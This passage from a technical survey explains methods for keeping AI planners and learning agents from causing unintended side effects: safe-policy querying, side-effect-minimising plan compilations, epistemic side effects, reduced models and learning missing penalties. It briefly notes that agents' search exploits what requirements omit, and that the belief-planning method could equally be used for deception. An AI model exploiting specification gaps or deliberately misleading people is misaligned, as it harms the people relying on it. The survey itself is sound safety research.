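The regret rule requires a safe policy to improve on, and the experiment guaranteed one by keeping carpets off the left and top edges of the grid. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) considers a robot that starts without a known safe policy. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it either finds a safe policy or proves that there isn't one. It aims to minimise the average number of questions rather than regret, so it needs an estimate of how likely each feature is to be free.

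Suppose one route requires a robot to open a door and cross a rug, and another requires it to open the same door and move a box. The probability that the user allows each action is 0.5 for opening the door and 0.6 for each of the other two. A robot that asks about the rug first, because the user is more likely to allow it, asks 2.24 questions on average. Asking about the door first reduces the average to 1.7, because a refusal rules out both routes.

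The method for finding such questions keeps two lists. One contains the features that each route would change, here {door, rug} and {door, box}. A locked feature in every set on this list proves that no safe route exists. The other contains the smallest sets of features that would block every route if all of them were locked, here {door} and {rug, box}. A free feature in every set on this list proves that a safe route exists. Each feature gets a score:

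p(free) × share of blocking sets containing it + p(locked) × share of routes containing it

The door scores 0.5 × ½ + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and the rug and the box score 0.5 each, so the robot asks about the door. A variant that needs more computation estimates how many questions will remain after each answer. It does better when, for example, the door is probably free but the rug and the box are probably locked.

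With 10 to 14 carpets, both versions needed nearly as few questions as the optimal strategy and took far less time. The optimal strategy took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets. The 2018 and 2020 experiments both used simulated answers instead of a real user's, so the results concern the number and choice of questions, not how well people answer them.

### Who has to write the list

The main objection to dont-disturb is that somebody has to list the constraints. A user who forgets to mention the rug in the goal may well forget it in the constraints too. Variables shorten the list, since one constraint can cover every file on a disk. A PDDL3 domain file lets one person write the list for everybody, but neither approach protects something nobody thought of.

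Locking by default means the user has to list what the robot may change instead of what it must leave alone. If the user forgets the rug, the robot asks about it or goes round it, and if the user forgets to say that the robot may move, it stands still. The user can see both mistakes before any damage occurs and easily correct them, so locking is the better default wherever mistakes could have serious consequences.

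The number of questions the robot may need to ask depends on how the designer describes the world. A rug described by one feature needs at most one question, whereas a rug with a feature for each of its fifty squares may need many. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking about one box on behalf of all boxes if the user treats them alike. They also consider "revertible" features, such as a door that the robot may open if it closes it again by the end, which amounts to a restore constraint that the robot can ask about. The method also requires that only the robot change the features. If a draught blows a locked door open, the linear program excludes the resulting state just as if the robot had opened the door, which may leave no permitted policy.

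Permission can also cover less than the user assumes. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, an open door lets the cat escape. If the robot's model has a feature for the door but none for the cat, the robot can only ask about the door, and the user has to realize that the cat could escape. Similarly, if the model leaves out dirt, neither forbidding changes to the rug nor adding a clean rug to the goal helps keep it clean.

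## Classical plans that preserve facts, other agents' goals and other agents' plans

Constraints require someone to list what the agent must protect or to answer its questions about what it may change. Klassen and colleagues instead have the planner choose, from the plans that reach the goal, one with the fewest side effects. They forbid no side effect outright, so an acceptable plan exists whenever the goal can be reached. Their planner can count the facts a plan changes, the goals it makes unreachable for other agents, or the plans of other agents that it spoils.

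### Facts, goals and policies

Fluent side effects are the ones counted in the basic STRIPS count. The box robot's route over the rug has four, and its route around the rug has three. A plan is fluent-preserving if no other plan for the same goal has fewer fluent side effects. A robot that looks for a fluent-preserving plan therefore goes around the rug, even if nobody has mentioned the rug.

The count covers only the final state. Klassen and McIlraith, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, give the example of someone who leaves the front door open while out buying groceries and locks it on returning. The final state is the same as if the door had been locked all along, but a burglar could have walked in. They suggest adding up the changes in every state the plan passes through, so that each further step with the door open makes the plan worse. They did not develop a method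 for computing such plans.

The count also gives a broken vase the same weight as a moved chair. A designer could assign weights by hand, but Klassen and colleagues wanted a definition of harm that works in any domain, so they consider how a plan affects other agents. They assume that the acting agent carries out its whole plan before some agent, possibly the same one, pursues its own goal. They compare this to roommates who cook separately in a shared kitchen and should each leave it usable for the next cook. The acting agent doesn't negotiate with the others or rely on their cooperation.

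A plan has a goal side effect on an agent if the agent could have reached some goal from the initial state but can no longer reach it from the state the plan leaves behind. The designer supplies a set H of goals that particular agents might pursue, with a weight w for each. The score of a plan π is

Σ w(Ĝ, i) · [agent i cannot reach goal Ĝ after π]

where the sum runs over all pairs of a goal Ĝ and an agent i in H, and the bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. A goal-preserving plan has the lowest possible score.

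A policy side effect is defined in the same way, except that H pairs each goal with a particular policy for reaching it. The side effect occurs if that policy would have worked before the plan but doesn't work afterwards. Every goal side effect is also a policy side effect on any policy that would have reached the goal. A policy side effect isn't always a goal side effect, because the agent may have another way to reach its goal. Even then, it has to make a new plan, and it may not know that the old one has stopped working.

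An agent that preserves only its own abilities can miss harms to other agents. For example, a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf can still get it down, but shorter agents can't.

### The truck, the beaver and the raccoon

Klassen and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a "Canadian wildlife" domain. A robot truck has to reach a factory on a grid, and it leaks oil onto every cell it touches. Animals can't enter an oily cell. Afterwards, a beaver may want to go to a tree or to some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The truck can clean at most three cells.

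If the truck drives straight to the factory without cleaning, it blocks all three goals. Keeping all three open would take four clean cells, so the truck has to choose:

| The truck's plan | Goals blocked | Planned routes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Drive directly and clean nothing | 3 | 3 |
| Clean cells so that the beaver can reach the tree and the raccoon the fountain | 1 | 2 |
| Clean cells so that the beaver can reach either the tree or the wood | 1 | 1 |

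In the middle row, the raccoon can get to the fountain, but not by its planned route. Both plans that include cleaning are therefore goal-preserving if all weights are 1, but only the last is policy-preserving.

The weights can represent the probability that a given agent will pursue a given goal next. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the raccoon will head for the fountain, a 20% chance that the beaver will head for the tree, and a 20% chance that the beaver will head for the wood. The middle plan then has a 20% chance of blocking the next animal's goal, and the last plan has a 60% chance, so the truck should keep the fountain accessible. Alternatively, the weights can represent how important it is to leave a choice open, even if nobody is likely to make it.

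### Counting changed facts with an ordinary planner

Klassen and colleagues compute such plans by rewriting the problem so that an existing cost-minimising planner can solve it. They adapt a technique by Emil Keyder and Héctor Geffner for soft goals, which a plan may miss with a penalty.

A version of the box problem with three fluents is enough to show how this works. At the start the rug is clean, a door is closed and the box is undelivered. The goal is box-delivered. The robot has four actions:

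- push-over-rug delivers the box and makes the rug dirty.
- open-door opens the door.
- push-through-door needs the door to be open and delivers the box.
- close-door closes the door.

The compilation gives all four actions a cost of zero and the extra precondition that a new fluent, "ended", is false. It then adds five actions:

| New action | Needs | Makes true | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| end | box-delivered | ended | 0 |
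| ✓rug | ended, rug clean | noted-rug | 0 |
| ×rug | ended, rug dirty | noted-rug | 1 |
| ✓door | ended, door closed | noted-door | 0 |
| ×door | ended, door open | noted-door | 1 |

The new goal requires ended, noted-rug and noted-door to be true. The planner must deliver the box before it can use the end action. No ordinary action is possible after the end action, so the rug and the door stay as they are. The planner must then account for each of them with the one action the state allows. This is the check (✓), with cost 0, if the fact is unchanged, and the cross (×), with cost 1, if it has changed.

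Three plans for the new problem are:

- push-over-rug, end, ×rug, ✓door: cost 1
- open-door, push-through-door, end, ✓rug, ×door: cost 1
- open-door, push-through-door, close-door, end, ✓rug, ✓door: cost 0

The planner returns the last one, and the robot carries out only the part before the end action. It goes around the rug and closes the door behind it, although the original goal required neither. This planner accounts for the final mess when choosing the route, whereas Weld and Etzioni's added tidying steps only after choosing a plan.

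Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues prove the method correct in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)*. They show that every plan for the new problem contains a plan for the original problem whose number of side effects is at most the new plan's cost. They also show that every plan for the original problem can be extended to a plan for the new one whose cost is at most the original plan's number of side effects. The lowest cost of a plan for the new problem therefore equals the lowest possible number of side effects in the original.

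The order of the checks doesn't affect the cost, but the planner may waste time trying different orders, since even eight facts can be checked in 40,320 orders. Klassen and colleagues fix one order in advance in their experiments.

### Preserving other agents' plans and goals

The policy-preserving version replaces the checks on facts with checks on other agents' plans. Suppose that the beaver is in cell A and plans to go through cell B to the tree in cell T. Regression works out what has to be true for the rest of this plan to succeed:

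- With no moves left: the beaver is at T.
- With one move left: the beaver is at B, and T is free of oil.
- With two moves left: the beaver is at A, and B and T are both free of oil.

The compilation turns each line into the precondition of a zero-cost check action. It also adds one cross action, which is always available at this stage and whose cost is the weight of the beaver's goal. If the truck has left oil on B, none of the three lines is true, so the planner has to use the cross action. If it has cleaned B, the last line is true and the planner can use the check action for that line. The lines for shorter remainders are useful when the acting agent has already done part of the other agent's work, such as opening a door that the other agent was going to open.

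Other agents' goals are harder to preserve because the planner isn't given the plans those agents would use to reach them, so it has to plan on their behalf. When the acting agent has reached its own goal, a "clone" action saves a copy of every fluent. A "reset" action then restores the saved state and lets the planner use the actions of one of the other agents. If the planner reaches that agent's goal, it takes a check action, which has zero cost. Otherwise it takes a cross action, which adds the weight to the plan's cost. It then resets the state and moves to the next goal on the list.

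For the truck, one best plan continues after the factory with these steps: clone, reset to the beaver, walk to the tree, check, reset to the beaver, cross off the wood, reset to the raccoon, walk to the fountain, check. The total cost is 1. The plan includes the animals' moves only to show that the animals can still reach their goals. Only the truck's actions before the clone action are executed.

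Klassen and McIlraith's earlier version kept a separate copy of the whole state for every possible future goal, and the acting agent's actions changed all the copies at once. With the clone and reset actions, one saved copy is enough for any number of goals.

### Results on ten problems

Klassen and colleagues tested the compilations on the wildlife problem and on nine problems from three standard planning domains. In zenotravel, aircraft carry passengers. In floortile, robots paint floor tiles and can't stand on a painted tile. In storage, hoists move crates into depots. The researchers made each aircraft, robot and hoist a separate agent. They used the planner LM-Cut, except for the goal-preserving compilations, whose conditional effects required another planner, LAMA.

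Only four of the ten problems had a possible future goal that any of the methods blocked:

| Problem | Possible future goals | Blocked by standard plan | Blocked by fluent-preserving plan | Blocked by goal-preserving plan | Planning time, standard | Planning time, goal-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 s | 38.0 s |
| Floortile-a | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 s | 56.4 s |
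| Floortile-c | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 s | 97.2 s |
| Storage-c | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 s | 16.2 s |

The evidence on other agents' plans is broader, covering 52 plans across the ten problems. Standard planning spoiled 40 of them, fluent-preserving planning 33 and policy-preserving planning 11. Some of this damage is unavoidable. In storage-c, for example, the policy-preserving plan spoiled three of the seven listed plans, the fewest possible.

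All three methods took at least ten times as long as standard planning. Preparing the problems also took time, because the program first writes out every action for every combination of objects. Klassen and colleagues made a version of storage-c with two irrelevant duplicates of each object. Compiling it for a fluent-preserving plan took 50 seconds instead of 0.9, and planning took 164 seconds instead of 7. A household robot would face far more irrelevant objects.

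### When fewer changes do more harm

In floortile-a, the fluent-preserving plan changed two facts instead of six, but it blocked a goal that the standard plan left achievable. Klassen and colleagues don't explain how this goal was lost, but a simple layout shows how it can happen.

Suppose two rooms are joined by a gap two tiles wide. A robot stands on one of these tiles and has to paint the other. If it paints without moving, it changes almost nothing else, but a second robot can't get through the gap because one tile is painted and the first robot is standing on the other. If the first robot steps aside after painting, it changes more facts, but the second robot can pass.

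Minimising changes failed here because leaving things alone preserves other agents' options only if nothing else has changed. Before the painting, the second robot could use the free tile, so the first robot's position did no harm. Afterwards the same position did cause harm, and helping the second robot required an additional change.

The wildlife results support this too. The fluent-preserving truck changed 13 facts instead of 17 but still blocked all three goals, because minimizing the number of changes doesn't favor cleaning the cells the animals need over any others. In floortile-c and storage-c, however, changing fewer facts did keep goals open. The number of changes is a rough guide at best, and a designer who knows anything about what other agents want should use that knowledge. The count is still useful when nobody knows who might be affected.

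### Weighing changes against cost

These compilations do not penalize the agent's ordinary actions. A fluent-preserving robot would therefore take a detour of a thousand steps to leave one more fact unchanged. If the box robot could walk without the box, it would also return to L1 after every delivery, because ending where it started would remove two side effects from the count.

*Planning with Minimal Disruption* (Pozanco, Morales and colleagues, 2025) keeps the action costs and adds a penalty ω for each changed fact. It calls the number of changed facts the plan's disruption. Disruption includes the changes the goal requires, but those are the same for every plan, so it ranks plans in the same order as the count of fluent side effects. In the paper's example, a truck must deliver two packages. Two plans use the same number of actions, but one leaves the truck at a customer's location and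 changes six facts, while the other returns it to its starting point and changes four. Adding the truck's return to the goal would work here, but in a large problem nobody knows beforehand which trucks can return without making the goal impossible.

They offer two compilations. The "lazy" one resembles the fluent-preserving compilation and adds up the changes at the end. In the problem with the rug and the door, suppose that each action costs 1 and each changed fact costs ω. Going over the rug takes one action and changes two facts (the box and the rug), for a total of 1 + 2ω. Going through the door and closing it takes three actions and changes one fact, for a total of 3 + ω. If ω is more than 2, the robot goes through the door, taking two extra actions to keep the rug clean.

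The lazy method gives the planner no information about how disruptive a plan is until the plan is complete. The "eager" compilation provides earlier guidance by adding a penalty to an action's cost for every fact that the action moves away from its initial value. However, it never removes the penalty when a later action undoes the change. Opening the door costs 1 + ω and closing it costs 1, so the route through the door costs 3 + 2ω. That is always more than 1 + 2ω, so no value of ω will make the robot spare the rug. The eager method is therefore a poor choice wherever avoiding side effects depends on undoing earlier changes, as it does for the truck in the wildlife domain.

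### Only the next goal

A goal-preserving plan protects each goal on the list separately. Suppose the plan leaves one egg in the kitchen, and one roommate may want an omelette while another may want a cake. Each goal is reachable on its own, so the plan has no goal side effects, but whoever cooks first uses up the egg the other needs. Klassen and colleagues call their treatment "somewhat myopic" because it considers only the goal that comes immediately after the plan, not sequences of goals. It also doesn't cover agents that act at the same time, which other researchers handle with social laws that restrict who may do what and when.

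The definition of a goal side effect is all-or-nothing, so making the raccoon walk ten times as far to the fountain doesn't count as one. Klassen and colleagues mention comparing costs as an alternative. They also warn that protecting the listed goals may damage unlisted ones. For example, the truck might drive through a nesting site to keep the fountain accessible. Anyone could also reverse the weights to find plans that obstruct other agents as much as possible.

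### Changes to what others believe

An agent can also cause harm by changing what others know. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) uses its title term for changes in agents' knowledge or beliefs that the objective did not specify. A robot that rearranges the cupboards leaves people with false beliefs about where things are, and one that tosses objects over its shoulder to clear a table may no longer know where they landed. True beliefs can also lead to harm. In one of the paper's examples, set during a pandemic, Bob wrongly believes that the mall is closed. His virtual assistant corrects him, so he goes there and catches an infection.

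Goal side effects don't capture the cupboard case, since people can still find the dishes by searching. Policy side effects come closer, because the policy "take the dishes from the right-hand cupboard" stops working. But moving the dishes counts as a policy side effect whether or not anyone told their owner.

To deal with beliefs more directly, Klassen and colleagues turned to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy from rewards. They built on Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), whose *Be Considerate* rewards an agent partly for how well others can do after it has finished. In the new version, the robot's reward at its last step is

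α₁ r + γ α₂ E[V(h, s)]

Here r is the robot's ordinary reward, γ is the discount factor, and α₁ and α₂ are weights. V(h, s) is the reward that a human can expect from then on, where s is the true state of the kitchen and h is what the human has observed. The value depends on both because the human chooses actions based on h, while the results of those actions depend on s.

In the experiments, a robot takes utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another, cooks, and puts everything away. The human can't see inside closed cupboards. A robot with its ordinary reward puts everything in the corner cupboard because that is quicker. A human who wants the dishes then needs seven extra actions, and one who checks only one cupboard never finds them. The robot with the new reward puts each item back where the human expects it, which takes four extra actions.

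A third robot also considered the human's future reward, but assumed that the human could see everything. It put everything in the right-hand cupboard, which would save such a human some steps. In another test, it knocked over a "wet floor" sign because a human who could see the water wouldn't need one, and the actual human slipped. The robot with the new reward went around the sign.

These results come from one small kitchen environment, and Klassen and colleagues wrote the human's possible policies by hand. The method also penalises a false belief only if it leads the human to do worse, so it does not protect someone who objects to being misled regardless of the consequences.

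*Planning with Epistemic Preferences* (Klassen, Muise and McIlraith, 2023) returns to classical planning and represents beliefs explicitly. An existing program converts statements such as "Bob believes the dishes are in the corner cupboard" into ordinary fluents, and the planner penalizes a plan for each preference about them that it leaves unmet. One type of preference is for agents to have true beliefs. In the smallest test problem, one of three agents has a secret, walks along a corridor and makes announcements that nearby agents believe. Achieving the goal alone takes five actions. With preferences for true beliefs, the plan takes six and satisfies two of the six preferences, at most three of which can hold at once. In the largest problems, with eight agents, the planner often ran out of time before it found the best plan. The method works equally well for deception, since the tests also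 included preferences for agents to have false beliefs.

### Learned models and richer vocabularies

All these methods require a model that can express the harm, and hand-built domains often can't express it. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) expect this to change as programs learn planning models from data. They argue that learned models make incomplete goals more likely but may also make it possible to compensate for them.

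When one person writes both the model and the goal, the two are usually consistent. Someone who has described what happens when a robot drives into a vase is likely to think of vases when writing the goal. Someone using a learned model may never have thought about vases. They may not know which fluents the model contains, or may misunderstand one, such as how small an object must be to count as "small". If learned models lead more people to use planners, more users will expect a planner to infer their unstated wishes as another person would.

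On the other hand, a general-purpose learned model might include a fluent for the vase even when the task is only about boxes. The planner could then detect that its plan breaks the vase and look for another, even if the user never thought of the vase. This is plausible but untested, because Klassen and colleagues wrote the domains in their experiments by hand. Having more fluents also makes a simple count of changes less informative, since one broken vase is easily missed among hundreds of trivial changes. Checking other agents' goals avoids this problem, but someone has to supply those goals, which Klassen and colleagues suggest could also be learned from data.

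They also ask for safety benchmarks in planning, because the standard competition problems are designed as if the goal were complete, and for programs that learn more of an action's effects than any one task requires. A model learned from deliveries, for example, would then still include a fluent for a broken vase.

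## Side effects that the planning model leaves out

A planner can count changed facts or blocked goals only if the harm appears in its model. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein study agents whose models leave it out. In one of Saisubramanian and colleagues' test problems, a self-driving car must cross a grid at the lowest total cost, where each move costs 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. The car's model includes everything that affects its arrival but omits the water it splashes on pedestrians when it drives fast through a puddle. On a route of 12 moves with three puddles, driving fast throughout costs 12 and slowing down for the puddles costs 15, so the optimal policy is to drive fast throughout and splash any pedestrians nearby.

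A policy is optimal only relative to a model, so a planner can work correctly and still cause side effects that its model leaves out. More computing time would not prevent them. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) describes a similar pattern in software written by AI agents, whose systematic search exploits whatever the requirements and the model of the environment omit.

Testing whether the car does its job is unlikely to reveal the omission. Saisubramanian (2023), in *Planning and Learning for Reliable Autonomy in the Open World*, distinguishes missing information critical to the task from missing details that don't affect the task but lead to side effects. If the model left out a wall, the car would hit it and fail, but it reaches its destination whether or not it soaks anyone. Some omissions become apparent only in new surroundings. In an example from the survey by Saisubramanian and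 colleagues, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea mistook a sleeping woman's hair for dust and locked onto it. Designers discovered the problem only after people in Asia had started using the machines.

Three gaps can cause such harm, and they need different remedies:

- **A missing penalty.** The car's state includes puddles and pedestrians, but its reward function counts only the cost of travel. Somebody can add a penalty and leave the rest of the model alone.
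- **A missing state feature.** The state includes only the car's position and speed, so a penalty for driving fast through puddles has nothing to refer to.
- **Missing outcomes.** The designers have a full model, but the planner ignores some of the things an action can lead to because this makes planning faster.

### The probability of a side effect

Saisubramanian and colleagues describe side effects with a function that is separate from the agent's model:

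N : Z × 𝓔 → [0, 1]

Z is the set of the agent's possible trajectories and 𝓔 is a set of environments. A trajectory ζ is a finite sequence of states and actions, (s₁, a₁), …, (sₙ, aₙ). N(ζ, E) is the probability that a side effect occurs when the agent follows ζ in environment E. In the box problem, N is 1 for the two pushes over the rug, but 0 for the same pushes if somebody rolls up the rug first. A separate penalty function measures how bad the effect is, taking the user's tolerance into account.

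A side effect is Markovian if it follows immediately from one action in one state, so that N depends on a single pair (s, a). Dirtying the rug is Markovian if the state includes the type of surface. Other side effects depend on a whole trajectory. For example, a passenger may not mind if the car occasionally drives fast through a puddle, but may object if it does so for more than a quarter of the route.

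A fixed penalty for each step cannot express this rule. On a route of 40 moves, the passenger accepts ten fast moves through puddles but not eleven. If each such move carried a penalty p, the total for ten would be 10p. That total has to be 0, so p has to be 0, and then eleven moves would go unpenalized too.

Adding memory to the state makes the side effect Markovian again. For example, the state could include a score that rises by 3 for each fast move through a puddle and falls by 1 for every other move. At the end, the score is positive exactly when fast puddle moves make up more than a quarter of the route. But on routes of up to 40 moves, the score ranges from −40 to 120, so the state space could become up to 161 times as large. The planner would have to track the score throughout, although it has no bearing on how to reach the destination.

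### Outcomes dropped to save time

Designers usually leave out an indirect effect because they forgot it, but in a reduced model they drop outcomes on purpose. Let θ(s, a) be the set of states that action a can lead to from state s. A reduced model keeps a subset θ′(s, a) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The most drastic version keeps only the most likely outcome, which makes every action deterministic.

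*Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) describes a robot on a sidewalk that has a 10% chance of sliding onto the adjacent street at high speed and a 2% chance at low speed. If these are the chances for each step, the chance of sliding at least once in ten steps is 65% at high speed and 18% at low speed. A model that keeps only the most likely outcome sets the chance of sliding to zero at both speeds, so the planner won't slow the robot down to avoid it.

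If the robot does slide, its policy contains no action for the state it is in. It has to stop in the street and plan again, and in the worst case it can no longer reach its goal. With the full model it might also slide, but it would have an action ready, such as driving straight back.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call such dangerous replanning a negative side effect. For a reduced model M′, they collect the states where it can happen:

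NSE(M′) = {s′ : T(s, a, s′) > 0, s′ ∉ θ′(s, a), and D(s′) is true}

T is the transition function of the full model, and D(s′) is true if planning in state s′ is risky. This use of "side effect" differs from the one in the rest of the literature because the harm is to the agent's own prospects. A robot that pushes a box over a rug exactly as planned has no side effects under this definition.

Restoring the full model everywhere would remove the problem but also the gain in speed. Adding detail only to the risky states would come too late, since the robot would already be in the street. The method therefore adds detail to the states that lead there:

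1. A person specifies which features make a state risky, such as being on the street.
2. The program takes short random walks through the problem to create small samples, solves them, and estimates how likely the agent is to reach a risky state from each state.
3. Where that probability is at least 0.25, the reduced model keeps every outcome of every action. Elsewhere it keeps only the most likely one.

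Saisubramanian and Zilberstein compared this "0/1" model with two simpler ones, which keep one or two outcomes per action everywhere. They used three domains: charging an electric car, driving round a racetrack, and sailing in changing wind. These are four of the 16 results for how often, on average, the agent reached a risky state without an action to carry out:

| Problem | One outcome | Two outcomes | 0/1 model |
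|---|---|---|---|
| Car charging, first reward function | 12.91 | 7.16 | 0 |
| Racetrack, Square-4 | 21.90 | 10.73 | 7.20 |
| Racetrack, Ring-5 | 26.20 | 11.58 | 17.00 |
| Sailing, 80(M) | 52.9 | 11.61 | 0 |

The 0/1 model had the fewest such cases in 13 of the 16 results, tied in one, and had more than the two-outcome model in two. Its plans cost 0.3% to 17% more than the optimum, compared with 9% to 88% for the one-outcome model. It cut planning time by at least 71% on the racetrack and sailing problems, but by only 21% to 46% on car charging.

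The threshold is a weak point because it reflects how likely a risky state is but not how dangerous it is. If the sidewalk robot has three fast steps left beside the street, its chance of sliding is about 27%, and the model includes the slide. With one step left, the chance is 10% and the model leaves it out, though the traffic is just as dangerous. The method also requires someone who has the full model and knows which states are risky, so it can't help with harm that nobody has modelled.

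### When feedback seems to contradict itself

An agent can learn a missing penalty from feedback only if its state description includes the features the harm depends on. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this by removing features in two domains. In the box-pushing domain, the program that predicts penalties normally receives the type of surface and whether the robot is pushing the box. In the low-fidelity version, it receives only whether the robot is pushing the box. In the driving domain, the program normally receives speed, puddles and pedestrians, and in the low-fidelity version only speed. In both domains, the agent learned less well and was less able to avoid side effects when these features were removed.

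A small example shows why. In the box experiments, a push costs 10 on one kind of surface, 5 on another and nothing elsewhere. Suppose the robot gets feedback on 100 pushes, 20 of them on the worst surface, 20 on the milder one and 60 on bare floor. With the surface type, the program can learn all three penalties. Without it, the program receives 100 identical inputs labelled 10, 5 or 0, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average:

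(20 × 10 + 20 × 5 + 60 × 0) / 100 = 3

The person giving feedback was consistent, and the signals conflict only because the state description treats different situations as the same one. More feedback would make the average more precise, but the state description still would not distinguish the rug from the floor.

The learned penalty can even favour the harmful route. At 3 per push, the penalty is 6 for the two pushes over the rug and 9 for the three pushes round it, so the robot has a second reason to cross the rug. Similarly, the car learns an average penalty for driving fast, which gives it no more reason to slow down at a puddle than on a dry road.

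The robot could learn which cells to avoid by their coordinates instead of their surface type, as long as the room never changed. If somebody moved the rug, the learned penalties would be wrong.

Conflicting feedback can also be a sign that a feature is missing. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020) describes a robot whose supervisor lets it open push doors by itself but not pull doors. If the robot can't tell the two kinds of door apart, the supervisor's answers look random. The robot may then never learn to open any door without help, which is inefficient but safer than guessing.

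In *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020), Basich, Svegliato and colleagues turned this into a way to find the missing feature. In their example, a robot's supervisor approves of it opening a closed door half the time and disapproves the other half. When the robot takes the door's size into account, it finds that the supervisor always approves for light doors and always disapproves for heavy ones. The program looks for situations it has met often but still can't predict the feedback for. It then checks which unused sensor features correlate with the feedback, trains a new predictor with the best candidate, and keeps that feature if predictions on held-out data improve enough.

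Basich and colleagues simulated a campus delivery robot whose planning model initially left out the visibility at crosswalks and the size and opening mechanism of doors. The robot could add features to its model, and they made some irrelevant ones, such as door colour, correlate closely with relevant ones. With randomly chosen deliveries, the robot ended up using the most cost-effective level of human involvement in nearly all states, while a robot that couldn't add features improved by only a few percentage points. When every delivery followed the same route, the robot crossed only one crosswalk and never found the missing feature there, because its data varied too little.

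The method can add only features that the robot's sensors already supply. A robot that can't tell rug from floor may detect that the feedback is inconsistent, but it has no feature to add.

### Remembering the trajectory with a finite-state controller

When a side effect depends on a whole trajectory, the agent needs memory as well as the right features. In *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2023) keep this memory outside the state description, in a finite-state controller. The controller has a fixed number of nodes and moves between them as it processes a trajectory, and its current node summarizes what has happened so far.

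In the driving example, the side effect is mild if the car drives fast through puddles with no pedestrians nearby for more than 25% of its route. It is severe if the car drives fast through a puddle near pedestrians. The controller classifies a trajectory as follows:

1. A labelling function turns each step into a few true-or-false statements: whether there is a puddle with pedestrians nearby, whether there is a puddle without them, whether the car is driving fast, and whether it has reached the goal.
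2. The controller moves to a new node with a probability that depends on its current node and these statements. Until the journey ends, it outputs nothing.
3. When the car reaches the goal, the controller moves to its final node and outputs "none", "mild" or "severe".

The training data contain complete trajectories with their correct categories, but not the controller's nodes, so the program learns with expectation-maximisation. It starts with a guess at the controller's probabilities, then repeatedly estimates which nodes the controller probably passed through on each trajectory and adjusts the probabilities to fit.

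The test problems also included a version of the box problem in which dirtying up to 25% of the rug is mild and dirtying more is severe. The program learned from 75 box trajectories and 300 driving trajectories. Its accuracy on new ones depended on the number of nodes:

| Nodes | Box pushing | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 67.0% |
| 6 | 69.0% | 74.3% |
| 7 | 86.0% | 89.3% |
| 8 | 91.4% | 92.8% |
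| 9 | 91.3% | 91.7% |

Srivastava and colleagues chose eight nodes for the box and seven for driving. Seven nodes are too few to track the running score exactly, so the controller approximates the 25% rule. However, the planner's state space becomes only seven times as large.

The planner works with pairs of a controller node u and an ordinary state s. The probability of moving to a new pair is

P(u′, s′ | u, s, a) = T(s, a, s′) · δ(u′ | u, σ)

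where σ stands for the true-or-false statements about the step, and δ is the controller's probability of moving from u to u′. A linear program then finds the best policy that keeps the expected frequency of each kind of side effect below a limit. It also limits the slack, which is how much worse the agent may do at its own task to achieve this.

Srivastava and colleagues set the frequency limit to zero and simulated each policy 10,000 times. The car's original policy caused a severe side effect in every run, while the new policy never did with a slack of 15%, 20% or 25%. The original box policy caused severe damage in 95% of runs. The new method found no acceptable policy for the box with 15% slack, but its policies avoided all damage with 20% or 25%.

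An earlier method, which attaches penalties to single actions, still caused severe side effects in at least 94% of the driving runs. That comparison exaggerates the value of memory, because the earlier method did almost as badly on Markovian side effects, which require no memory, even with a perfect model of them. Srivastava and colleagues attribute this to how the method divides the slack among states, which can leave too little in any one state for a precaution that needs a lot of it, such as wrapping the box.

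The controller also can't make up for a missing feature, because its designer has to supply the labelling function. For example, a car that can't detect puddles can't keep track of them.

### Recent work on finding the gaps

Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, work with less information than Srivastava and colleagues. A person only accepts or rejects whole trajectories or their opening parts, and nobody specifies a cost for each step or a threshold. A neural network takes over the role of the controller and updates a summary of the trajectory at each step. It estimates the probability that the agent has not yet broken the unknown rule as a product:

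P(no violation so far) = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₜ

Each factor lies between 0 and 1. If the factors for three steps are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.40, the probability falls to 0.39, and the method attributes most of the drop to the third step. In tests on 12 control tasks, the method learned policies that satisfied the hidden constraints. It assumes that later actions can't undo a violation. This assumption fits a rule such as "no more than five splashes", but not a limit on the share of the route spent in puddles, because a car that starts in a puddle can later bring its share below 25%.

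Other researchers look for missing penalties. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a person showing a robot how to carry a coffee cup past a laptop. The cup stays upright in every demonstration, but its distance from the laptop varies. Either the person doesn't care about the laptop or they were concentrating on the cup. Both would lead to the same behaviour, so the robot can't tell which is true. It compares how much each feature varies in the demonstrations with how much it varies in simulations that optimise it and in simulations that don't. It then names the features it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations.

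In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, only requests that named the feature improved the learned reward on average, and the gain was small (0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1). The requests always named the correct feature, so the study tested the wording of the requests and not the detection. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to decide which behaviours a person should compare. Merker and colleagues assume a list of candidate features, so their method can discover that the laptop matters only when the list includes distance to the laptop.

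Missing features are harder to detect. *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) uses a score to check whether past observations help to predict the next one. If they do, the current observation leaves something out. Mysore added noise that carried over from one step to the next and tested whether the score rose as this dependence grew stronger. It rose reliably in 7 of 16 combinations of environment and learning algorithm, but fell in 8. Even a score that measured this perfectly could miss side effects. If the positions of the robot and the box are enough to predict where both will be next, the score will be near zero even if the rug gets dirty.

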